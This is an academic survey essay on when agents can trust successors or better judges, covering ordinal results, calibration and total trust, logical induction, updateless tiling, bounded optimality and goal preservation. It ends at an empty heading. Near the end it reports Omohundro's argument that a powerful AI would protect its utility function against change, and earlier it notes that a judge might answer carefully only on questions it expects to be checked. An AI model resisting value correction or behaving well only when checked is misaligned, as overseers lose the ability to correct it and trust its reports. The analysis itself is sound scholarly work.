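The decline in trust is not limited to one workaround. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) proves that if a truthful agent knows the code of its truthful successor and knows that the successor is truthful, then the agent exceeds the successor on a certain measure of mathematical knowledge. An agent is truthful if everything it knows is true, and it knows a fact if it would list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows.

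The measure uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other counting numbers, followed by ω + 1, and so on. Counting down through the ordinals always ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a finite number such as 5,000, which leaves at most 5,000 more steps.

Alexander represents ordinals by programs that print programs. A program that stops without printing anything represents 0. A program that prints only that program represents 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 represents 2. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever represents ω. In general, a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and it represents the smallest ordinal above all those its outputs represent. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal above all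 those represented by programs it can recognise as notations.

Now suppose that a parent builds a successor, knowing its code and knowing that it is truthful.

1. The parent imagines telling the successor to list, for eternity, all the programs that it knows to be notations.
2. Using the successor's code, the parent writes a program *P* that would print exactly this list. It does not have to run *P*.
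3. Since the parent knows that the successor is truthful, it knows that everything on the list is a notation. It therefore knows that *P* is a notation too.
4. *P* represents the smallest ordinal above everything on the list, which is the successor's score. The parent recognises *P*, so the parent's own score must be higher.

If each successor builds another in the same way, their scores form a decreasing sequence of ordinals. Such a sequence cannot go on forever, so the line of successors must end. An agent can print a copy of its own code, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful, because the agent's score would then have to be higher than itself. Alexander notes that logicians have constructed endless descending chains of theories, but says these work only in languages too weak for the agents he has in mind.

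He compares the result to Darwin's principle that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another. The theorem has a similar exception. If two agents each write half of a successor's code and keep their halves secret, neither knows the whole code. They can both trust the successor if they trust each other, and the theorem no longer implies that its score is lower than theirs. This doesn't show that the successor will score higher. A single ancestor that built both agents may still outrank the successor if it can work out the successor's code and truthfulness from theirs.

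The successor may still be much faster than its parent and better at solving practical problems. Alexander suggests that a line of agents could appear to improve for generations while its mathematical knowledge declined. He doesn't claim that his score is the one true measure of intelligence. His agents also know every logical consequence of what they know, which no bounded agent does. The proof considers only what the successor could list from its code. A successor that read books or ran experiments could learn things that its parent couldn't work out from the code.

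### Machines whose offspring prove more

Logicians can build an endless series of systems that are stronger in a different sense, each proving more than the one before. Alan Turing, in "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals" (1939), started with a system such as arithmetic and added the statement that it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the new system proves more than the old one. Repeating the step gives a third system, a fourth and so on, and the process can continue from a system that combines all of these. In 1962, Solomon Feferman used a stronger addition, roughly that whatever the system proves is true, and showed that every true statement of arithmetic has a proof somewhere in such a progression.

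Someone still has to find the right system, so this is not a practical way around Gödel's theorem. Beyond the finite stages, each system depends on a program that describes how the earlier stages fit together. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, Turing's method could produce a system that proves it, but the program behind that system describes the stages correctly only if the conjecture has no counterexample. We would therefore have to know that the conjecture is true before we could know that the program is correct.

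John Myhill applied similar ideas to reproduction in "The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction" (1964), arguing that machines can have offspring that prove more than their parents do. A simple version is a machine that lists the theorems of arithmetic and builds another machine with one extra axiom, stating that its parent's system is consistent. The offspring follows the same instructions, so the sequence of machines never ends. If the axioms of arithmetic are true, everything these machines prove is also true.

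Myhill's machines do not contradict Alexander's theorem because they don't have to know that their offspring are truthful. A machine in this line can know its offspring's code completely and can reason that if its own axioms are true, then its system is consistent and the extra axiom is true. But it can't prove that its own axioms are true. A mathematician who trusts arithmetic can see that the whole line is truthful, but by Alexander's argument, anyone who knows both this and the machines' code scores higher than every machine in the line.

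The two results also measure strength differently. Adding a true consistency statement lets a machine prove more theorems but does not help it recognise notations for larger ordinals. Myhill's later machines also compute nothing that the first could not, since the first could list all their theorems by running every descendant in turn. Lu (2026) proves in *The Computational Boundary of Inference* that a system that modifies itself finitely many times stays at the same level of computability.

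Lu contrasts this with revising an answer until it settles, which can reach a higher level. For example, an evaluator could judge whether a program halts by answering "no", running the program, and changing its answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its final answer is always right, although no computable procedure that always halts could achieve this. But someone who sees the answer "no" generally cannot tell whether it is final, so the evaluator may give them little to rely on now, even if it is certain to be right eventually.

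A machine can also build better successors by following a score, without proving anything. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) simulated collections of up to about a million programs. Each program proposed others at random, with its own fixed probabilities, and a proposed program took over if it had a better score. The score was based on the expected number of steps from a program to the best one in the collection. The expected time to reach the best program grew roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size, so squaring the size about doubled the time. However, Wang had to calculate the scores beforehand, which took longer than checking every program to find the best one.

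## The view that calibrated trust is enough

A patient who takes a doctor's advice has no proof that it is right. She may only believe that the doctor is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the things he is 90% sure of are true. Some philosophers and agent foundations researchers think this kind of belief can justify relying on a better judge, or on a more capable successor, without proof.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that an agent defers to an expert when she would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than her own. They show that this is equivalent to a condition on her beliefs called total trust. Let *X* be any quantity she is unsure about, such as tomorrow's temperature or the payoff of a bet. She totally trusts the expert if, for every *X* and every number *t*, her estimate of *X* is at least *t* on the supposition that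 the expert's estimate is at least *t*. In symbols, E(*X* | E\*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*, where E is the agent's expectation and E\* is the expert's.

### A bet on someone else's judgement

Suppose an agent thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and must bet one unit at even odds on whether it is. Her expected gain is 0 whichever side she takes. Now suppose a judge is about to report either 90% or 10%, which she thinks equally likely. If she believes the judge is calibrated and bets on the side the judge rates more likely, she expects to win nine times in ten, so her expected gain rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

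The gain disappears if she doubts the calibration enough. If she thinks the side the judge favours is right with probability *c*, her expected gain is 2*c* − 1, which is 0.4 when *c* is 0.7 and 0 when *c* is 0.5. Her *c* can be 0.5 without her thinking that the judge knows nothing, since she may think it equally likely that the judge is calibrated and that someone has swapped its reports, so that "90%" means 10%. Calibration is also not enough by itself. If half of all claims are true, a judge who reports 50% for every claim is calibrated, but following it gains her nothing.

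A judge that is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% is still worth following on an even bet, but not on every bet. Suppose the agent can risk four units to win one. The judge, reporting 90%, would accept because it expects to gain 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 units. The agent, using the 70% figure, expects 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 units, so she would not want the judge to decide for her, and she doesn't totally trust it.

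Dorst and colleagues show that total trust is also equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a probability and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. The agent's estimate of 50% always scores 0.25. She expects a calibrated judge that reports 90% or 10% to score 0.09. If the judge makes the same reports but is right only 70% of the time, she expects it to score 0.25, no better than her own estimate.

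However, total trust does not require perfect calibration. *Local Trust* describes a judge, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure. An agent still does better by letting her decide than by deciding alone, as long as it hands over the decision before hearing her opinion. This result doesn't depend on unusual stakes. For illustration, suppose Alice reports 0%, 75% or 100% equally often. She is always right when she is certain, but only 70% of the claims she puts at 75% are true. A ticket costs 0.72 and pays 1 if the claim is true. Alice will wrongly buy it at 75%, losing 0.02 on average, but she will also buy it at 100%, gaining 0.28. An agent deciding alone would think the claim about 57% likely and never buy the ticket.

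### Experts who doubt themselves

A simpler rule, which philosophers call Reflection, requires the agent to adopt whatever probabilities she learns the expert has. Dorst and colleagues reject it because it fails for modest experts, who aren't certain that their own opinions deserve deference. Suppose the agent wants to follow the best available forecast and learns that it is Maria's, but Maria is only 80% sure that her forecast is the best. If the agent copied all of Maria's opinions, the agent would also be only 80% sure of this, even though she has just learned that it is true.

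A repaired version, New Reflection, tells the agent to adopt the opinions Maria would have if she too learned what her own opinions were. That removes the contradiction, but it lets an agent count as deferring to someone who is reliably wrong. Suppose a program gives rain a 10% chance whenever rain is coming and a 90% chance whenever it isn't. The program knows this about itself but cannot see its latest output. If it learned that it had printed 10%, it would become certain of rain, and so would the agent. The agent's opinions therefore match the ones New Reflection asks for, even though every forecast favors the wrong outcome. Total trust rules this program out because it never rains when the forecast is at least 90%.

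### Knowing one's own probabilities, but not exactly

An agent that wants to trust its own later beliefs needs probabilities about its own probabilities, which can lead to paradox. One example is the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 50%". If the agent knew its probability was 40%, it would know the sentence was true and should be certain of it. If it knew its probability was 50% or more, it would know the sentence was false and should give it a probability of zero.

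In "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues avoid the paradox with a reasoner that knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. Under their reflection principle, if the reasoner's probability for a sentence *φ* lies strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, the reasoner is certain that it does. In symbols, if *a* < P(*φ*) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(*φ*) < *b*) = 1. The paradoxical sentence gets a probability of exactly 50%. The reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, and between any closer limits on either side of 50%, but is undecided about whether the probability is below 50%.

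Christiano and colleagues proved that coherent probabilities of this kind exist, but no program could calculate them. A related tool, the reflective oracle, lets computations look ahead to the output of any computation, including their own, so that an agent can form hypotheses about agents like itself. Abram Demski objects in *Seeking Collaborators* that this does not solve the problem of Vingean reflection. Trusting someone is easy when you can foresee their every move, and no real agent can look ahead like that.

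### A market that learns to trust its later prices

In "Logical Induction" (2016), Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues described a reasoner that a computer could run, at least in principle. A traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this test is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. Someone who has finished a long calculation can win money from someone who hasn't. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required only that their reasoner not be easy to exploit.

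Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence on a finite list. The price is both the reasoner's probability for the sentence and the cost of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. Polynomial-time programs called traders buy and sell tickets at the day's prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor therefore has to learn any pattern in its mispricing that an efficient program could detect, because otherwise some trader could use the pattern to make such profits.

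One consequence is a theorem about self-trust. Let *φ*ₙ be a sentence that the reasoner considers on day *n*, let *f*(*n*) be some later day, and let *p*ₙ be a probability. Then

Eₙ(*φ*ₙ × *I*ₙ) ≳ *p*ₙ × Eₙ(*I*ₙ).

Eₙ is the reasoner's expectation on day *n*, and *φ*ₙ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. *I*ₙ depends on the reasoner's probability for the sentence on day *f*(*n*). It is 0 if that probability is at or below *p*ₙ, rises smoothly across a narrow band just above *p*ₙ, and is 1 beyond the band. The band is there because of paradoxical sentences like the one about 50%. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

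In words, if the reasoner supposes that its later probability for a sentence will be above *p*, its present probability for that sentence is at least about *p*. This is the total trust condition applied to single sentences, with the reasoner's later self as the expert. For example, on day *n* the reasoner may have no idea whether the digit of π at position 2ⁿ is even, and so give this a probability of 50%. By some much later day it will have calculated the digit. If on day *n* it supposes that its later probability will be above 99%, its probability on that supposition is at least about 99%.

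The reason is roughly that a reasoner who kept violating the condition would lose money to a patient trader. Suppose the reasoner values a ticket at only 0.60 today, conditional on its own later price for the ticket exceeding 0.90. A trader can buy the ticket for 0.60, with a refund if the later price doesn't exceed 0.90. If it does, the trader sells and makes at least 0.30.

The guarantee holds only in the limit. The theorem puts no bound on how long a particular reasoner will take to reach a given level of self-trust, so it doesn't establish that the reasoner's beliefs today meet the condition. Demski and colleagues note that the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, and it can make finitely many mistakes even about things it is certain of. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow to use.

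### When an agent has no reason to change itself

An agent may believe that its later self will be better informed and still have reason not to leave it in charge. Suppose a predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads gains $45 on average. After seeing heads, an agent that considers only what it can still gain will refuse to pay. Its earlier self, foreseeing this, would want to modify it.

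Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in, so it pays. Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. They look for conditions under which an updateless agent trusts itself.

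For an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance, the proof takes one step. For any plan that includes a self-modification, there is another plan that produces the same outward behaviour without one. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the second plan does just as well. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that works everything out in advance has no unpredictable later self to trust.

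An agent can instead choose each response when it needs it, but then it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it will press a red or a green button twice, and won't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above two-thirds, it expects to get more by pressing red, even though pressing green twice would be best.

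Theorem 3 of *Understanding Trust* assumes that such traps do not arise. Imagine a robot that could solder its own circuits today to guarantee that it takes the train tomorrow.

1. Soldering has the same value as pretending to solder and then taking the train anyway. This is the fairness assumption again.
2. That cannot be worth more than the best possible combination of an action today, without soldering, and a choice tomorrow.
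3. The robot knows that its later self will choose by the same rule, and believes that this rule will do at least as well as the choice in the best combination. It can therefore do as well by leaving tomorrow's choice open.

The theorem shows that the robot does not strictly prefer to change itself. The robot may still be indifferent, so it is reflectively consistent but not necessarily reflectively stable. The theorem also applies only to modifications that fix one later response.

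The proof requires a coherent prior, meaning starting probabilities that obey the laws of probability, and logical omniscience, meaning the agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Omniscience matters most in the third step, where the robot must value tomorrow's choice as highly as if it knew what it would choose, although it does not need to know. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and concede that this almost violates the principle that one cannot predict a more capable agent. Deep Blue's makers expected it to make good moves, but they could not have put an exact value on each one.

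In "Communication & Trust" (2025), Demski has the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its later reasoning. Demski previously treated self-modification as a separate kind of action that always works as intended. The new approach is more realistic, since a robot may accidentally damage its circuits, but Demski considers it only an incremental improvement.

### Trust without omniscience

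A limited reasoner cannot simply combine updateless choice with logical induction. An updateless agent acts on the plan it would have made at the start, but a logical inductor's first beliefs are nearly arbitrary, so a plan based on them would be terrible. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act on new information unless it has a good reason not to.

Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the coin problem in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them, and pay as long as it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. They don't yet know how to get the same behaviour when an agent gains information by thinking.

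An unreviewed note from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption of omniscience. If the agent may misjudge the value of its later choice by up to *ε*, then no self-modification can look more than *ε* better than leaving itself unchanged. The note also argues that if an agent learns by recording whether recommended actions deliver the promised rewards, its average error falls to zero over time. The basic version still assumes that what the agent does in one situation is independent of what it does in another. The note offers ways to drop this assumption, one of which requires the agent to explore its environment.

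Even if the argument is correct, the agent's average error can fall to zero while large errors continue. Suppose the agent badly misjudges itself on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. These are only 100 of the first 10,000 days, and the proportion keeps shrinking, but the bad days never stop. The agent could make a permanent self-modification on any of them. Demski and colleagues expect that realistic theorems will have to restrict permanent changes, because a learning agent never sees all their consequences.

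### Questions whose answers never arrive

The agent in the betting example needs some reason to believe that about 90% of the claims to which the judge gives 90% are true. The obvious reason is a track record. If a calibrated judge gives 90% to each of 100 unrelated claims, usually between 84 and 96 of them will be true, so a hundred settled claims are enough to distinguish this judge from one who is right 70% of the time. But a track record is good evidence only about claims like those in it. An agent often wants a better judge for questions that she cannot settle, such as whether a punishment is just, and nobody has a track record on those.

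She can do better if she can settle any single question with a lot of effort. She asks the judge a thousand questions, then picks fifty at random and settles them. The judge could not have known which ones she would pick, so its record on the fifty is fair evidence about the rest. For questions she cannot settle with any amount of effort, she has to assume that calibration carries over from the questions she can. The assumption is especially risky if the judge can tell the two kinds apart, since it could be careful on the ones she will check and answer the others without regard for accuracy. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for researchers who might work with him, Demski gives a general reason for this concern, which is that intelligent agents can break otherwise robust patterns, often deliberately.

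Logical induction doesn't supply the missing evidence. Its self-trust theorem covers even sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute, because a trader can profit from the difference between earlier and later prices without waiting for a proof or refutation. On these sentences, the reasoner learns to agree with its later self, but no proof ever tests whether its later self is right. It may be impossible to ask more of a reasoner on such questions, but the patient believes much more than this about her doctor.

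### From a later self to a different judge

Trusting another judge is harder than trusting one's later self. A later self normally remembers what the present self knows, while another judge may lack some of it. Suppose that when a doctor is 90% sure a drug is safe for a patient, he is right nine times in ten. One of his patients knows she is allergic to the drug and hasn't told him. She should not defer to his 90%, even though he is calibrated across all his patients. Telling him about the allergy would solve the problem, but an agent cannot always tell what another judge needs to know.

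Another judge may also have different goals from the agent's. Total trust justifies making decisions with the expert's probabilities and the agent's own goals. A financial adviser may know exactly how likely each fund is to rise and still recommend the one that pays her the highest commission. Her client can avoid this by asking only for the probabilities and choosing the fund himself, provided she reports them honestly. This protection disappears when a successor has to make too many choices, or make them too quickly, for anyone else to use its probabilities and make each choice themselves.

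Demski treats trust in a different judge as an open problem. His current project, as MATS describes it, uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent an AI's progress, and asks when the first should trust the second. If the human inductor can see the AI's prices, it should learn to follow them on questions that get settled soon enough, because a trader who copied a better judge would otherwise profit. But two logical inductors can approach different probabilities on sentences that no proof ever settles, so they may never agree, however long they run. Demski can imagine researchers completely solving self-trust for limited reasoners without learning much about when people should trust an AI, because the solution might apply only to agents whose values are already fixed.

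## The view that standards should fit the agent's resources

Proofs, track records and debates all take time that an agent could spend on something else. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires her to act on everything that follows from what she knows. The digit follows from the definition of π, so she should calculate it, even if the effort outweighs the prize.

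Some economists, psychologists and AI researchers conclude that the theory sets the wrong standard for her. They would judge a bounded agent by what an agent with its resources could do. On this view, the standard that would be best if thinking took no time or effort may be wrong for such an agent, and devising a better one may not be worth the effort. For example, a clinic that spends 500 hours writing a guideline that saves half an hour per patient loses time if it treats fewer than a thousand patients.

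### Good enough

The rational agent of economic theory knows all its options, ranks every outcome and calculates which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) found no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. He suggested that they often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and take the first option they find that is good enough. He later called this satisficing.

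Someone selling a house might regard anything above $15,000 as satisfactory. A critic could object that she would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replies that offers may come one at a time, so she has to accept or refuse $16,000 before she knows whether anyone will offer more.

Simon also tried the idea on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. He looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, considered Black's replies, and tried another move if one of them spoiled the win. He needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each position because he was looking for a good move rather than the best one.

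An agent's "aspiration level" is the boundary between what it finds satisfactory and unsatisfactory. This level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. The satisficer that might build a maximiser has a fixed threshold instead. An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can also widen its search.

Simon shows what setting the level perfectly would involve. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and must sell by Friday. On Friday she takes whatever she is offered, which is $15,000 on average. On Thursday she should refuse anything lower, which raises her expected price to about $16,700. On Wednesday she should refuse $15,000 too. On each day, the right acceptance price is what she can expect to get by refusing and choosing well afterwards. But to calculate it, she needs to know the probabilities of all later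 offers. Simon's seller doesn't know them, so she starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts her price until she accepts one.

Simon did not regard this as a failure to be rational, because he treated the limits on an organism's speed and its capacity to calculate as part of the problem it has to solve, even though they lie "within the skin". An essay published by Edge applies the same idea to psychology experiments in which people depart from the classical theory, and suggests that the experimenters may be comparing them to the wrong standard.

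However, satisficing works well only if the aspiration level is reasonable. A seller whose aspiration level is too low will sell too soon, and she can't detect the mistake from the rule alone.

### What more thought is worth

In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a way for an agent to decide when to stop computing and act. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the loss from delaying action. The agent performs the most valuable computation available, and acts when none has a positive value.

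Suppose an agent has to choose between two equally likely answers, and gains *x* if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. A quick test is right 80% of the time and uses resources worth 1, so the agent expects to gain 0.80*x* − 1. A careful test is right 95% of the time and uses resources worth 10, for an expected gain of 0.95*x* − 10. The careful test is better only if 0.15*x* is more than 9, that is, if *x* is more than 60. When *x* is 100, the expected gain is 85 with the careful test and 79 with the quick one. When *x* is 40, it is 28 with the careful test and 31 with the quick one. If *x* is less than about 3.3, the agent should skip both tests and guess.

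The order of the tests matters too. An agent that has already run the quick test must still spend the full 10 on the careful one, so it should continue only if more than about 67 is at stake.

Valuing computations one at a time can mislead an agent. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows that an agent which treats each computation as its last tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision. Suppose 40 is at stake, and the agent can repeat the quick test with a fresh, independent chance of error. After one result, a single further test seems worthless, because the agent would keep its answer if the test agreed and be back to even odds if it disagreed. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore stops, with an expected gain of 31. An agent that continues until one answer leads by two will be right 94% of the time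 after an average of about three tests, for an expected gain of nearly 35.

The results might keep cancelling out, so there is no limit on how many tests this agent could run. Certainty would be worth only 20 more than a guess, yet the agent will run more than 20 tests in about one in 90,000 decisions. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. But even an agent that deliberates perfectly may sometimes lose more utility by deliberating than the decision was worth.

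Developers of AI agents use the same reasoning. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to systems that operate software through a graphical interface, and weighs the benefits and drawbacks of reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results. Besides thinking, the system may have to act on its environment to observe something.

### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a computation also takes time. According to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), this calculation is generally intractable, although an agent can approximate the value. Horvitz and Breese point out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that the resources an agent uses to reason about how to reason are no longer available for carrying out the solution.

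With 80 at stake, for instance, the careful test is better than the quick one by 3. If working this out lowers the agent's payoff by 5, the agent would have done better to pick either test without thinking. But it could hardly have known that without further thought, which would lower the payoff again. As *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the problem, perfecting one level of reasoning requires another reasoner above it.

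In Lipman's example, an agent chooses between $100 and a payment that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent could guess, or test the number on a computer. If it didn't know which program to use, it could buy a book of algorithms, but it would first have to decide whether the book was worth buying.

The simplest answer is to stop by habit or by rule. Simon's seller never estimates what further information would cost her. Agents can also learn such rules. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested a method for choosing computations on three kinds of problem, one of which was deciding when to stop, and it performed close to optimally. It was still useful in an emergency management scenario after they counted the time the method itself took.

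A rule ends the regress because the agent follows it without first deciding whether to, but the rule may not suit the next case. "Always use the quick test" is a good rule for someone whose decisions are usually worth about 20, but when 1,000 is at stake, following it leaves her 141 worse off.

In his own, more theoretical work, Lipman asked whether economists contradict themselves when they assume that an agent with limited rationality chooses the best decision procedure. He starts with the agent's possible actions and adds every way of computing which one is best. The agent may be unsure about those computations, so Lipman adds this uncertainty, then every way of reducing it, and so on. He looks for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those options.

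Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on is not generally enough, because a procedure might use computations from all of these levels and so belong to none of them. Lipman proves that continuing through the infinite ordinals eventually reaches a fixed point, provided that no single computation can reveal too much. At that point there are no further options to add, and the agent chooses whichever option seems best to it.

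This means the economists don't contradict themselves, but it doesn't help the agent much. The economist builds the hierarchy, and the proof shows that a fixed point exists without showing how to find it. No procedure in the model can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure. What seems best to the agent may also be far from best. Lipman imagines an agent with a list of 45,000 strategies, in which the second is always better than the first. The agent will probably notice this and avoid the first strategy, but it may not if the better one is in row 20,000 instead.

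### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. They ask which program would do best on the actual machine, given its speed and memory. A chess program that searched every line to the end would choose the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. Choosing the best deliberation for each move doesn't solve the problem, since that choice is often harder than choosing the move itself.

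That "bounded-optimal" program is the program *l* that maximises *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), the expected value of running *l* on machine *M* in the range of environments *E*. The value includes the effects of any delay. As Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence*, a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the highest value.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a machine that has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose one procedure takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5 on average, while another takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slower procedure finishes in time on 30% of letters and is worth 0.21. The faster one finishes in time on 50% and is worth 0.25. If the next letter always took 8 seconds to arrive, the slower procedure would be better.

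A program can be bounded-optimal without computing a justification for how long it deliberates. Even a program that always follows a crude rule is bounded-optimal if no other program for that machine would do better on average.

Someone still has to find the best program for the machine. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as external to the agent, since it defines the problem that a designer has to solve. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and they admit that they don't know which plays chess best. They do find provably best programs for simple tasks like sorting mail, but for those tasks they know which procedures are available and how the deadlines are distributed, and the time they spend on the proof doesn't slow the sorting.

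An agent that designs itself must search for a better program on its own machine while the letters pile up. A program that searches for a better one and then switches to it is still a program for that machine, and in a familiar environment it will do worse than one that had the better method from the start. So bounded optimality relies on a criterion that the agent usually can't compute. This criterion resembles the named standards discussed earlier, which an agent can state but not apply.

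The criterion can still guide the agent, which can run two programs for a while and keep the one that does better without knowing which of all possible programs is best. Russell and Subramanian also propose a weaker standard, which roughly requires that the program would match the best one on hard enough problems if its machine were faster by some constant factor. The designer may also be someone who has already done the search, such as a teacher, or the agent itself at a time when it had nothing urgent to do.

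Simon saw part of this difficulty when he wrote that to say which of two decision procedures is more rational, one usually has to construct a broader criterion that covers both. Fitting a standard to the agent's resources makes it easier to follow, but working out what the standard is may therefore require greater resources.

### Changing the limits

Those who think agents can exceed their limits also object that an agent's resources are not fixed. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, gives the example of multiplying large numbers. When people who know long multiplication fail, it is mostly for lack of working memory, and a scratchpad lets them solve many more problems by the same method. A group can divide a calculation among its members, and an institution can keep records so that nobody has to repeat an inquiry that took years.

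A well-fitted standard can go out of date when the agent's resources change. Suppose a new instrument reduces the cost of the careful test from 10 to 2. The test is then worth using once about 7 is at stake, instead of 60. An agent whose decisions are each worth 50 would gain 6.5 per decision, so an instrument costing 800 would pay for itself after 124 decisions. An agent that took its limits as given might never consider buying one.

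Simon would agree that the agent should consider buying the instrument. He distinguished how to act within one's limits from how to extend them, and he did not say that only the first matters. But the agent has to use its current abilities to decide whether to buy the instrument. Some limits also remain whatever it buys, such as the one Turing proved on deciding whether programs halt.

More resources also don't help an agent that doesn't change its methods. Fleig-Goldstein notes that a rule for choosing chess moves may be excellent for a program that looks five moves ahead and poor for one that looks fifty ahead. He works with resource rationality, the study of what strategy would best achieve a goal in a given environment under given constraints. In *Humans*, Griffiths describes it as closely related to bounded optimality.

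Fleig-Goldstein uses it to explain what it means for a person or an AI system to be committed to a norm. He defines "meta-reflection" as the capacity to keep performing as well as one's constraints allow when those constraints change, and argues that having this capacity toward a goal is necessary and sufficient for being committed to it.

Two vegans might both eat meat if they were starving on a desert island. The first thinks it would be wrong but lacks the resolve to refuse, while the second thinks the norm makes an exception for survival. If both took a drug that strengthened their resolve, the first might refuse the meat and the second would still eat it. Fleig-Goldstein would say that the first has a limited commitment to a strict norm and the second a full commitment to a less strict one. On this account, an agent can hold a standard it cannot yet live up to, and other people can find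 evidence of this by easing its limits.

One weakness of the account, which Fleig-Goldstein partly acknowledges, is that any behaviour is the best possible under enough constraints. He therefore requires researchers to identify the physical facts that hold a system back, which he considers the hardest part of the project. His test also seems to confuse commitment with skill. A novice doctor who gets a new scanner may use it badly for months, while an experienced colleague adapts at once. On this test, the novice's failure to do as well as her new resources allow counts as a limit on her commitment to her patients, although she may care about them as much as her colleague does.

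## Whether stable values block better criteria or guide them

Fleig-Goldstein's first vegan holds a standard she can't yet live up to. An agent may also hold a standard that is mistaken, and it can judge any proposed replacement only by the values it has now. Some AI researchers infer that a capable agent would refuse any criterion that conflicts with its present one. But people travel, go to university and have children knowing that these things may change what they care about, so their present values don't seem to block every such change.

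### The case for keeping one's goals

In a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would try to protect its utility function. Suppose a malicious arsonist could persuade a book-loving system to want to burn books. The system would then work against what it wants now, so it has good reason not to listen, just as Gandhi has good reason to refuse the pill.

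An agent needs some self-knowledge to act on this argument. *Preference stability* points out that a less advanced agent may not understand which changes to its code would lead to which outcomes. It might then want to improve itself while preserving its goals but not know how.

Omohundro describes three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own utility function, such as keeping the function's stored value at zero, and the agent could achieve this only by changing the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is strategic. Suppose a trader cares only about money, and a rival could steal 100 from her. Retaliating would cost her 150 and gain her nothing, so the rival expects no retaliation and steals. If she could make herself value revenge and show the rival that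 she had, the rival would not steal and she would keep the 100.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that many different agents might adopt similar values for strategic reasons, and that the changes they made would probably depend on how intelligent they were. Still, the trader's love of money determines whether she becomes vengeful. An agent can therefore have reason to change its values, but it judges the change by the values it already has.

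### Three ways to score a change

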